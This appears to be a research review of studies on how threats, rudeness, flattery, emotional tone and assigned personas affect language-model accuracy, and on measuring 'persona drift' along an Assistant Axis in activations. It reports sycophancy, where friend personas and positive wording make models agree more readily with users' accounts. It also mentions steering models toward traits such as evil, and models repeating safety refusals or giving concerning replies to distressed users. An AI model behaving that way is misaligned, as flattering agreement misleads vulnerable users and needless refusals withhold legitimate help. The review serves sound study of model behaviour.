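Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* They compared a plain prompt with eight others on five models: two versions of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The others included the career sentence, tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The questions were 198 from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

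Testing eight prompts on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five differences were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about two on each. All but one of the fifteen involved the Gemini models, and most were small. Scores dropped most with a prompt containing an email that said the model would be shut down if it failed, because the Gemini models often responded to the email and never answered the question. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that fear of shutdown impairs a model's reasoning.

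The biggest gain was close to 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its own work, and that success would earn a billion dollars. This combines role-play, a threat, a bribe and a hint to check the answer, any of which could have helped, and Meincke and colleagues regard the result as a quirk of one model. On GPQA, they also gave the models a standing instruction to act as a very intelligent assistant who follows instructions directly, which may have made the threats less able to change the character the models simulated.

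Scores on single questions changed much more, by as much as 36 points up and 35 down. Meincke and colleagues conclude that prompts can have large effects on individual questions but that nobody can predict which ones. Chance could account for much of this. If a model gets a question right half the time and is asked it 25 times with each of two equally effective prompts, the two scores will differ by 36 points or more about once in 60 tries. The experiment allows almost 12,000 such comparisons. Models won't get every question right about half the time, but they probably do so on enough questions that chance alone should produce some changes this large. Rerunning the questions whose scores changed most would show whether they change in the same direction again.

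### Rudeness

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported a result suggesting that insults improve accuracy. They asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

On a 50-question set, though, 4 points is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar's significance tests treated the ten runs as the sample. More runs make the scores on these 50 questions more precise but give no information about other questions. They acknowledged that the set was small and called the experiments preliminary.

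Soon afterwards, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of prefixes on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions from six subjects of MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark. The models tended to score slightly lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. The largest gaps were about 3 points, in philosophy, for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons within individual MMLU subjects were significant, and two or three would be expected by chance.

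The steady rise in accuracy with rudeness didn't reappear in a rerun either. In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) gave GPT-4o the original 50 questions again for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones.

The same paper contains the largest effects in this literature. Four models answered 570 MMLU questions with a single letter each, in prompts written in seven tones, this time including flattery and death threats. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within about 2 points across all seven tones. But GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 82.4% with a neutral prompt to 71.2% with a threatening one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's fell from 70.9% to 60.5% with a flattering one. The choice of questions doesn't plausibly explain either drop.

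Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone affects how much reasoning a model does. On this view, GPT-5-nano treats a threat as a possible attempt to get around its safety rules and reasons about that instead of the question. They say the details are speculative. This explanation is an alternative to the persona-shift account, because the same persona could be answering with less thought.

A third experiment gives it some support. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave the same four models the same 570 questions, but told them to reason step by step before answering. The big drops disappeared. GPT-5-nano scored 86.9% under threat and 86.4% with a neutral prompt, and Flash Lite's score with flattery was within 1.4 points of its neutral score. No model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points across the seven tones. Reply length did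 vary, by up to 44% in Flash Lite.

If threats had made the model skip its reasoning, making it reason every time would fix the problem. However, Kumar and Dobariya also rewrote the threats and flattery to make the prefixes similar in length, and the new wording may have affected the result. The result also doesn't rule out a persona, since working step by step could help a careless character answer correctly too.

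They also examined Flash Lite's errors, which few of these studies do. In 25 cases it answered correctly with the neutral prompt and wrongly with the rude one. Its total scores imply that the reverse happened in about eight cases. In around 20 of the 25, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. For example, on a question about launching something from a moving truck, the model given the rude prompt applied the standard 45-degree rule and dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant. With the neutral prompt, it worked through the calculus. It also rechecked the options before finishing more often with the neutral prompt.

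The persona-shift account needs this sort of evidence, because a hasty person would both take shortcuts and skip checks. But the rude prefix told the model not to waste time and to answer immediately, so a careful assistant who follows instructions would hurry too. Following instructions doesn't fully explain the behavior either, since Flash Lite's replies to rude prompts were on average 35% longer than its replies to neutral ones.

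### What is left for a persona to explain

If a fearful or threatening sentence regularly made the model simulate someone less competent, accuracy should fall on most kinds of question, especially hard ones. On the whole it doesn't. The model does better on some individual questions and worse on others, and these changes cancel out, as we would expect if any extra words changed a few borderline answers.

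The persona-shift account could still hold if the new character knows more about some things and less about others. In that case, the gains and losses should cluster by subject and recur when researchers reword the emotional sentence. The evidence for clusters is thin. Dobariya and Kumar found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy varied by 18 to 23 points in the most tone-sensitive subjects, including law and formal logic, but with ten questions per subject, that is a difference of about two questions.

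The averages can't rule out a small shift, either. In the earlier invented example of a strongly post-trained model, one urgent sentence lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Suppose a sentence changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions, correcting some answers and spoiling others. Detecting a net loss of 0.2 points would require around 50,000 questions, far more than any of these benchmarks has. So the results fit equally well with a well-anchored Assistant that emotional wording shifts slightly and one that it doesn't affect.

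Of the rival explanations, added information and plain rewording fit the results best. They account for the answers to the email and the damage from paraphrasing, and probably for the spread on social questions. If emotional words helped by making the task more salient, scores should rise fairly consistently, and they don't. The intensity test gives little support to a change of mood, since "extremely afraid" had hardly more effect than "afraid". However, those sentences describe the user's fear and may never have affected how the model represents the Assistant's fear.

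The drops in GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite are the best candidates for a persona shift because they are large and depend on the tone. Testing this would require reading the failed answers and applying the neutral control and internal measurements described earlier, but only the companies that own these models can measure their activations.

Accuracy also measures only a small part of the character a model simulates. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, report that positive wording made answers both more accurate and more sycophantic. A test that scored only accuracy would have shown only the improvement. Similarly, a model might answer a frightened question about ibuprofen and lisinopril with the same facts as a calm one but omit the advice to ask a pharmacist, and a multiple-choice test would miss the omission.

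## Telling the model outright to be an expert, a novice or a friend

A role-play prompt such as "You are a physicist" names a persona directly, while emotional wording can at most hint at one. If naming a persona hardly changes how many questions a model answers correctly, hinting at one should usually change it even less. The persona-shift account could then be true but explain very little about how emotional wording affects accuracy.

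This argument assumes that naming a persona shifts the model toward it at least as much as hinting at it does, which may be false for a chatbot. Post-training teaches a model to carry out requests, so it may treat "You are a ten-year-old" as a request for an impression. The model would then still mostly simulate the Assistant, imitating a child's voice but answering as accurately as ever. A frightened tone makes no such request, so it might change what the model infers about the writer of the reply without producing an impression.

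Some evidence suggests that chatbots are poor at playing someone else on request. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. Each model received part of a real conversation and wrote the human's next message. The base models assigned real human messages about the same probability as their own output. The post-trained models, which were explicitly instructed to play the user, assigned real messages much lower probability than their own. Kang and colleagues also argue that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of context. If they are right, hinting at a persona should have little effect either.

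The argument also needs evidence about low-skilled personas. The default Assistant already tries to answer as an expert would, so "You are an expert" may add nothing, while a tone that suggests a novice could still make the answers worse.

### The experiments of 2023

The first studies suggested that naming a persona had a strong effect. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz et al., 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on a game with two slot machines that paid different amounts on average. Each game lasted ten turns, and the prompt asked what the model would choose if it were 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20 years old. Older personas won more, explored less and relied more on what earlier turns had shown, which is roughly how children change as they grow up. Winnings did not differ significantly with age between 20 and 60.

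They also gave Vicuna questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The model scored highest when told to be an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in a related subject and lower still as an expert in an unrelated one. But they didn't test the model without a persona, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*, so we can't tell whether the right expert persona raised the score or the wrong ones lowered it.

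In another of their experiments, ChatGPT described types of car and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify the cars in photographs. Accuracy was about 4% when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% when it played a twenty-year-old. A change in manner was enough to cause this drop, even without a loss of competence, because the toddler persona talked about things like the sound a car makes, which doesn't help to tell one car model from another.

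Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, used a longer set-up. They told ChatGPT that it was, for example, an excellent maths teacher, sampled several replies in which it accepted the role, and placed the best one before every question. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 benchmarks. It rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of joining the last letters of several words.

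The gain on the letter task probably has little to do with a teacher's knowledge. In the example Kong and colleagues give, ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer immediately with the plain prompt, but worked through the words one at a time when playing the teacher. They describe role-play as an indirect trigger for step-by-step reasoning. On a coin-flipping task, ChatGPT was told to play a coin, and accuracy still rose from 55.2% to 89.4%, though "Let's think step by step" raised it further, to 98.8%. The gain on AQuA is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT already wrote out its steps there and the step-by-step instruction added only 0.4 points. But the role prompt included the statement that the teacher always teaches maths correctly, which is an instruction as well as a description.

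Personas could also lower a model's scores substantially. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 demographic personas to four models and tested them on 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. None of the personas justified a lower score. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that physical disability does not affect mathematical ability, but its scores were on average 33% lower, in relative terms, when it played a physically disabled person than when it played an able-bodied one. Playing simply "a human" made no significant difference.

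A simulator that has learned stereotypes from its training text could behave like this. But 58% of the errors under the disabled persona were refusals that cited the disability as the reason, and a refusal doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge to answer. The model also made more reasoning errors when it did answer, though. One of the three role instructions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to guess what those are. The problem was smaller in GPT-4-Turbo, where 42% of the personas lost accuracy on at least one dataset, compared with 80% in the main version of ChatGPT-3.5.

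*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), the largest test of the period, tried 162 personas on 2,410 MMLU questions, using open models from four families. No persona did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. None of the personas had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

Zheng and colleagues found that picking the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy a great deal, but they found no reliable way to predict that persona in advance. The gain therefore means little, as with picking the best of EmotionPrompt's eleven sentences afterwards.

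Some prompts described the user instead of the model, as in "You are talking to a fireman". These are the closest to emotional framing, because an emotional sentence also tells the model something about the user without assigning the model a role. They led to only slightly higher accuracy than prompts that assigned the role to the model. So on factual questions, stating outright who the user is seems to matter about as little as stating who the model is.

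### Expert roles on newer models

Later work mostly agrees that expert roles do little for accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 Wharton School report by Basil and colleagues among the studies that found small or unpredictable effects on benchmarks. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in all. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks.

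Giving the model an irrelevant name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure uses the worst of twelve names or six colours on each task, so it exaggerates the usual effect, but these personas also lowered accuracy significantly on average. A person's favourite colour has no bearing on their competence, so when a persona prompt lowers a score, part of the loss may come from the extra sentence rather than the character.

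Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even relevant expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. They tentatively suggest that the description puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test a long instruction that mentions no persona, which would have checked this directly. In two models trained to reproduce another model's written reasoning, every persona improved scores on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise matched the task, so the gains are hard to attribute to the character's knowledge.

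The main evidence that expert roles do help comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, they tested 20 models, many of them small or old, on seven benchmarks. They report that expert roles often beat both a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt, by as much as 44 points. GPT-4o's score on AQuA rose from 72.4% to 80.3%.

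The 44-point gain is suspect. Gemma 3 12B scored 67.3% on AQuA with a role, but only 20.9% with the plain prompt and 23.2% with the step-by-step one. AQuA questions have five options, so both baselines are close to guessing, yet the same model solved 86% of a set of grade-school maths problems with the plain prompt. The scoring program looked for the first part of the reply that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a role could change the score by changing the reply's layout, without improving the mathematics. On the grade-school problems, where the answer is a number, all five OpenAI models scored within 1.4 points of their better baseline when given a role, and four scored below it.

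The choice of role mattered too. Khan and colleagues tried eight roles on some models and used the best one. GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% on AQuA when it chose its own role, compared with 80.3% with the plain prompt. Expert roles may still help some weaker models, but these results don't show that the models gained an expert's knowledge.

### Is it easier to lower performance than to raise it?

If a model is a simulator, personas should lower accuracy more easily than they raise it. A model can write a character who knows less than it does, as in Andreas's example of Pat and the bowling ball, but it can't give a character facts that the model never learned. In the earlier invented example, putting all the weight on the careful persona raises accuracy by 4 points, while putting it all on the hasty one lowers it by 16. This asymmetry grows as the default Assistant gets closer to the model's best performance.

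The results above tend to support this, since expert roles seldom help much and some other roles do serious harm. But simulation isn't needed to explain them, because any disturbance tends to hurt a model that is already doing well, as the names and colours did. If simulation is the cause, a persona with less knowledge should do worse than an irrelevant one, and should make the mistakes such a person would make.

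Education is a simple test, because more schooling should mean higher scores. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate, and found that each step up added about 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. Scores rose with education, as expected, but the gap among real people on questions about law, chemistry and algebra would surely be much wider.

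Models seem to follow persona instructions only superficially, and this is even clearer when they are told to be children. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had six models take a Norwegian reading test as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11. The prompt mentioned that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 got 68.7% of the answers right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The newer models' scores were generally further from the children's.

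Another possible explanation is that the model always gives a typical pupil's most likely answer. If seven pupils in ten answer a question correctly, that answer is the correct one. Over a whole test of such questions, the model would score 100%, even if its estimates of how often children go wrong were exact. A faithful simulation would have to vary from pupil to pupil, but *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that role prompts produce one generic student, whose accuracy depends on the model and the prompt.

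Balog and Bakken brought the model's answers closer to those of real pupils by limiting the information it could use, after describing a child to it had failed to do so. They had it extract a limited number of points from the text and then answer from those alone, as a rough imitation of a child's working memory.

More detailed instructions help in some cases. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and which misconceptions it held. The researchers examined 130 conversations in which the pupil departed from its profile at least once. In a subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the departures consisted of knowledge or methods the pupil wasn't supposed to have. The study included only conversations with a departure, so this figure doesn't measure how common departures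 are.

They then replayed the moments at which a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge. For the subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3-chat made the same kind of mistake in 61.7% of attempts when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when it also had the conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest that keeping the misconception conflicted with responding helpfully to the teacher. More capable models generally kept to the profile better, the reverse of the pattern on the reading test. One likely reason is that the reading test specified only an age, while these profiles specified the errors, and a model needs to be good at subtraction to reproduce a particular child's errors exactly.

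Novices also reason differently from experts, and models don't reproduce this well. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares real learners' spoken reasoning with continuations written by models playing novices. The models' versions were wordier, more coherent and more focused on the solution. Real novices often express frustration and self-doubt, and those feelings affect what they try next. The paper attributes the emotional language in the models' versions to learned patterns of wording. If that is right, a model can write an anxious sentence and then solve the problem as competently as before.

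This supports reasoning from named personas to implied ones, at least for knowledge. "Please hurry, I'm scared" contains less information about what the person writing the reply doesn't know than "You are a ten-year-old" does. If telling the model it is a ten-year-old fails to produce a child's mistakes, a frightened message is unlikely to produce a nervous amateur's. The message could still make the model check its work less, because that doesn't require detailed information about what someone doesn't know.

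### Manner and caution change more easily

Roles have larger effects on how models carry out open-ended tasks. Ji and colleagues took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and ran each on eight models with and without the role. Another model graded most of the replies. The role raised scores for expert depth by 8 to 20 points in six models and hardly changed them in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. It lowered compliance with strict formatting rules, such as a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 points in all eight.

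A loss that large and consistent suggests that roles have more than superficial effects. It fits a persona shift, since a cardiologist writing a guideline would care about the treatment and probably forget about the commas. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the role is one more instruction competing with the others.

Whether the extra depth is an improvement depends on the reader. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. Roles worked best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where a structured answer and a discussion of risks are useful. The plain prompt did better for explanations of concepts in law, finance, science and technology, because its answers were shorter and clearer.

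An assigned role can also change how cautious a model is. When Hu and colleagues gave a model the role of a "Safety Monitor", the share of attacks it refused on one test of resistance to harmful requests rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. But the role's title is almost an instruction to refuse, so the model may only have been following instructions.

The prompts in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) are more informative because they contain no instructions on how to behave. One described GPT-5.6 as a close friend of the person who wrote the message, and the other as the person's licensed therapist. A third condition assigned no role. The model replied to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people either vented or asked for advice, and two other models rated 8,930 of the replies on three scales. "Soothe" measured comfort, "Reframe" measured attempts to offer another way of seeing the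 situation, and "Endorse" measured agreement with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame.

The table shows the changes from the condition without a role, in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out the replies' scores were.

| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more comforting, but the friend agreed with the user more and the therapist less. The friend was 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist to accept the user's explanation of events. The gap in endorsement grew when Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length, so longer replies don't explain it. Most people would expect this difference between friends and therapists, and neither prompt asked for it. The difference is therefore better evidence of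 a change in character than the Safety Monitor result, although the model could also be following a stereotype of each role while remaining the Assistant.

Endorsement is hard to judge, and even two clinically trained raters agreed only moderately about it. The model judges' scores did match the average of the two raters' scores fairly well. Ordinary readers noticed only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked, and they found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Users' ratings could therefore stay the same while the advice became less critical.

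The posts had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the friend persona had less knowledge than the therapist persona. The difference between them can matter even if their knowledge is the same. If someone writes that they have been taking ibuprofen with lisinopril and are sure it's fine, a chatbot playing a friend could have all the relevant knowledge of pharmacology and still be more likely to agree.

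It is also less clear that naming a persona affects endorsement more than hinting at one does. Replies to people who were venting scored 0.31 SD higher on Endorse than replies to people seeking advice, or 0.23 SD higher after adjusting for differences such as topic, length and negative emotion. The difference is at least as large as the effect of telling the model to be a friend. However, the two groups of posts describe different events, and some of the people venting may have had better reasons to be angry. A fairer test would describe the same event in calm and in distressed words, leave the model's role unstated, and compare how readily the model agrees.

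## Conversations with distressed users and drift from the Assistant

People who confide in a chatbot rarely assign it a role first. Lu and colleagues studied this situation by having simulated users talk with three open models about code, writing, personal troubles or the nature of AI. They tracked how far the models' activations moved from those of the default Assistant. The activations stayed close during coding but moved much further away when the user was working through emotional problems. This is some of the most direct evidence that an emotional conversation can change the character a model simulates, though its strength depends on what the distance between activations measures.

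### From traits to a map of roles

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a character trait or a role. Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding trait directions in 2025. According to Lu and colleagues, the method derives each direction from a description of the trait, and Chen's team used the directions to steer models and to detect changes in character after further training. Marks and colleagues report that the traits included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that adding a trait's direction caused the matching behaviour. They also report that system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data could all move a model along these directions. A prompt alone can therefore cause such a shift, but those prompts asked for the trait or demonstrated it, unlike messages from a frightened user.

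Lu and colleagues applied a similar method to whole characters. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, with five prompts to bring out each one. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question once under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role from each model.

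Models don't always play the role they are given, so GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each reply was fully, partly or not in character. A reply was partly in character if the model showed some of the role's attributes but still called itself an AI. Lu and colleagues discarded the replies that were not in character and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the rest. Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to each question and leaves what the replies in that role have in common. Because they kept full and partial performances separate, they got 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

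They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the roles differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Although the vectors contain thousands of numbers, just 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In 18,777 Assistant replies from ordinary chats, however, these persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the replies' subject matter and sentence structure.

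The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant lies almost at the consultants' end, but it is nearer the middle on each of the next nine directions.

### The Assistant Axis

This pattern led Lu and colleagues to define a direction that measures how Assistant-like a reply is:

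Assistant Axis = mean activations of the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

The first average comes from replies to the same 240 questions, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". The second uses only the replies that were fully in character. Since both averages cover the same questions, the difference between them should mostly reflect which persona is answering. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end of the axis, while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" lie towards the other end.

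Steering models along the axis changes their behaviour. Lu and colleagues had the models play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked them questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually played the role but still described themselves as AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the Chinese lab that developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose.

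The new character also depended on the model. Qwen tended to invent a human life, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities. A low projection onto the axis therefore shows that a reply is unlike the default Assistant's, but doesn't identify which character it resembles. In its plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic goes a little further and describes models as drifting away from the Assistant and beginning to role-play other characters.

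The axis seems to build on something present before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about religious callings. Completions of "I would describe myself as" included more traits like "friendly" and "helpful" and, in Gemma, fewer like "anxious" and "impatient". Marks and colleagues regard this as direct evidence that post-training selects one region of a space of characters the model already has.

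If the Assistant end of the axis favours therapists, a model that responds to a distressed user like a therapist should stay near that end. Surprisingly, the model moved away from it in these conversations, which suggests that it took on a different persona. That persona may be closer to the friend in the experiment by Chi and colleagues, who endorsed users' accounts of events more readily than the therapist did.

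### Four kinds of conversation

For each of the four subjects, Lu and colleagues wrote five user profiles, and Kimi K2 suggested 20 topics for each profile. This gave 100 conversations per subject, each lasting up to 15 turns. The model under study had no system prompt, and a second model played the user. The researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in the user role, in case one of them behaved unusually, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of the model under study over its reply and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

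The projection fell slightly during coding and writing but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. It ended up much lower in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. None of the models was a frontier model, and all of them answered without reasoning first.

Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, though their next analysis suggests the change is less gradual than the name implies. They converted each user message into an embedding and tried to predict the projection of the reply that followed. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the projections, but for only 10% of the variation in how much the projection had changed since the model's previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model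 was before. If so, the projection falls over a conversation largely because the user's messages become more intimate, and a practical question should bring it back up. In one of their case studies, a model that had been playing an unethical character returned to the Assistant's range after the user asked for some ordinary explanations.

The two figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Successive messages in a conversation tend to resemble each other, so a single message could predict the change between replies poorly even if earlier turns mattered a great deal. Adding the previous projection to the regression would be a better test. The higher figure also pools all four subjects. If coding replies averaged 2 units above the midpoint and therapy-like replies 2 units below it, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, then knowing only the subject, and nothing about how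 the user felt, would give an R² of 0.80.

### Distress or subject matter

The experiment can't separate tone from topic, because the two varied together. The users in the therapy-like conversations were distressed, but they also discussed different subjects from the programmers, wanted comfort instead of code, and received replies with different kinds of sentences. Any of these differences could have lowered the projection onto the Assistant Axis. Researchers construct the axis by comparing answers to the same questions, which largely cancels out the effect of topic, but that effect remains when they compare a reply about grief with one about a failing test.

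The messages that preceded the lowest projections also suggest causes other than distress. Some were emotional disclosures, such as a user's account of a pottery class where their hands shook badly. In others, users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experiences, or asked for creative writing in a particular voice. A low projection is unsurprising when a user asks for a rougher, more ironic text, because the user is asking the model to write unlike the Assistant. The discussions of AI show that a model can move far along the axis even when the user is not distressed.

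The missing control is a set of conversations that vary the tone but keep the subject the same. One user could ask calmly about ibuprofen and lisinopril over 15 turns, while another makes the same requests in the same order but sounds frightened. In a second pair, a nurse and a grieving person could each ask for the same general information about bereavement. If tone causes the drift, the projection should be lower for the frightened and grieving users. If the subject causes it, the projection should be low in both bereavement conversations. The researchers would have to write the users' messages in advance, because a simulated user who responds to the model would soon make the paired conversations differ in more than tone.

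*Many Are My Names* comes closer to this control. The researchers had Gemma 3 4B, a small model, reply as itself, play four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and write stories, then broke down its activations into features. In the middle layer of the three they examined, the Assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the four characters but only 7 with the people in the stories. This fits the earlier evidence that an assigned persona keeps parts of the Assistant, so drift may add to the usual character more than replace it.

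Part of what the model adds is a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, which they identified through two features. One was active in 4.3% of samples when the model replied as the Assistant, in 45% when it played the English teacher, and in at least 97.5% for each of the other three characters. When the researchers turned both features down, the model sounded like an assistant describing a character. When they turned them up, the text became more literary and the characters deeper.

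This feature also responded to users' emotions when the model had not been given a role to play. The researchers had 100 neutral everyday passages rewritten to express 25 emotions, and the feature was active most often for stress (23%) and anger (16.2%). In some of these cases, the Assistant became theatrical and wrote stage directions for itself. The feature was active about three times as often when the emotion was the user's own as when it was someone else's. Both cases used the same underlying passages and list of emotions, so the subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference.

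However, the rewriting changed more than the tone. In one example, a passage about a broken luggage handle became happy news that the airline had agreed to pay for it. The samples also didn't include the neutral passages, so the comparison is only between emotions. Playfulness activated the feature in about 6% of samples, regardless of who was feeling playful, which suggests that vivid language may matter as well as distress.

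A small follow-up did include neutral conversations. Another model played the user for ten turns, starting from one of 12 emotional or 12 neutral messages and keeping the same mood throughout. In Gemma, the feature jumped immediately in the emotional conversations and averaged 72% of its role-play level, compared with 0.9% in the neutral ones. The immediate jump was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the emotional messages for activating this feature in Gemma.

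In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was inactive in the first reply to the emotional messages but rose to the role-play level by the fourth turn. This gradual rise fits the idea that several weak cues add up, as in the earlier invented example of the careful and hasty personas. It could also occur if only the latest message mattered and the simulated user became more emotional as the conversation went on. The change inside the model didn't always show in its replies, since in 3 of the 12 conversations Llama kept repeating safety refusals although the feature was active.

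*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users who had conditions such as depression, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). These users approached the chatbots with six kinds of intent, including planning something risky and seeking to depend on the chatbot. As a control, psychologically healthy simulated users approached with the same six intents. They received significantly less concerning replies, so intent alone doesn't explain the bad replies. The effect also depended on the combination of condition and intent. Users with OCD generally drew less concerning replies, except with certain intents, which doesn't fit a general rule that distress makes chatbots worse. Because the audit measured only behaviour, it can't show whether the chatbots' character changed or whether the same Assistant handled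 a harder conversation badly.

Drift also occurs when no one is confiding in the model. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from 10 organisations in long sessions of agentic coding, where a model carries out many steps of programming work largely by itself. Many of the models drifted, mostly in how they described themselves and in their style of speech, some almost immediately and others only after tens of steps. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, so the models in them may have stayed stable partly because the conversations were short.

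### What else moves the projection

Even a controlled experiment needs a reliable measure of character, and the language of a conversation can change the projection as much as its mood might. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) constructed an Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two independent English axes had a similarity of 0.969, while the English axis's similarity to those of other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

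They also projected the model's default replies in each language onto the English axis. In all 30 other languages, the average fell below the limit that Lu and colleagues use to decide when a model has strayed too far. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Assistant really is closer to role-playing in languages with little training text. The English axis may also partly measure how much a reply resembles an English one. In either case, a model answering in Swahili can look as if it has drifted even though nobody has upset it or asked it to be someone else. A sympathetic reply might also look like drift for ordinary reasons. So might a change of mood, as noted earlier, so researchers would also need to measure an emotion vector such as "calm" in these conversations.

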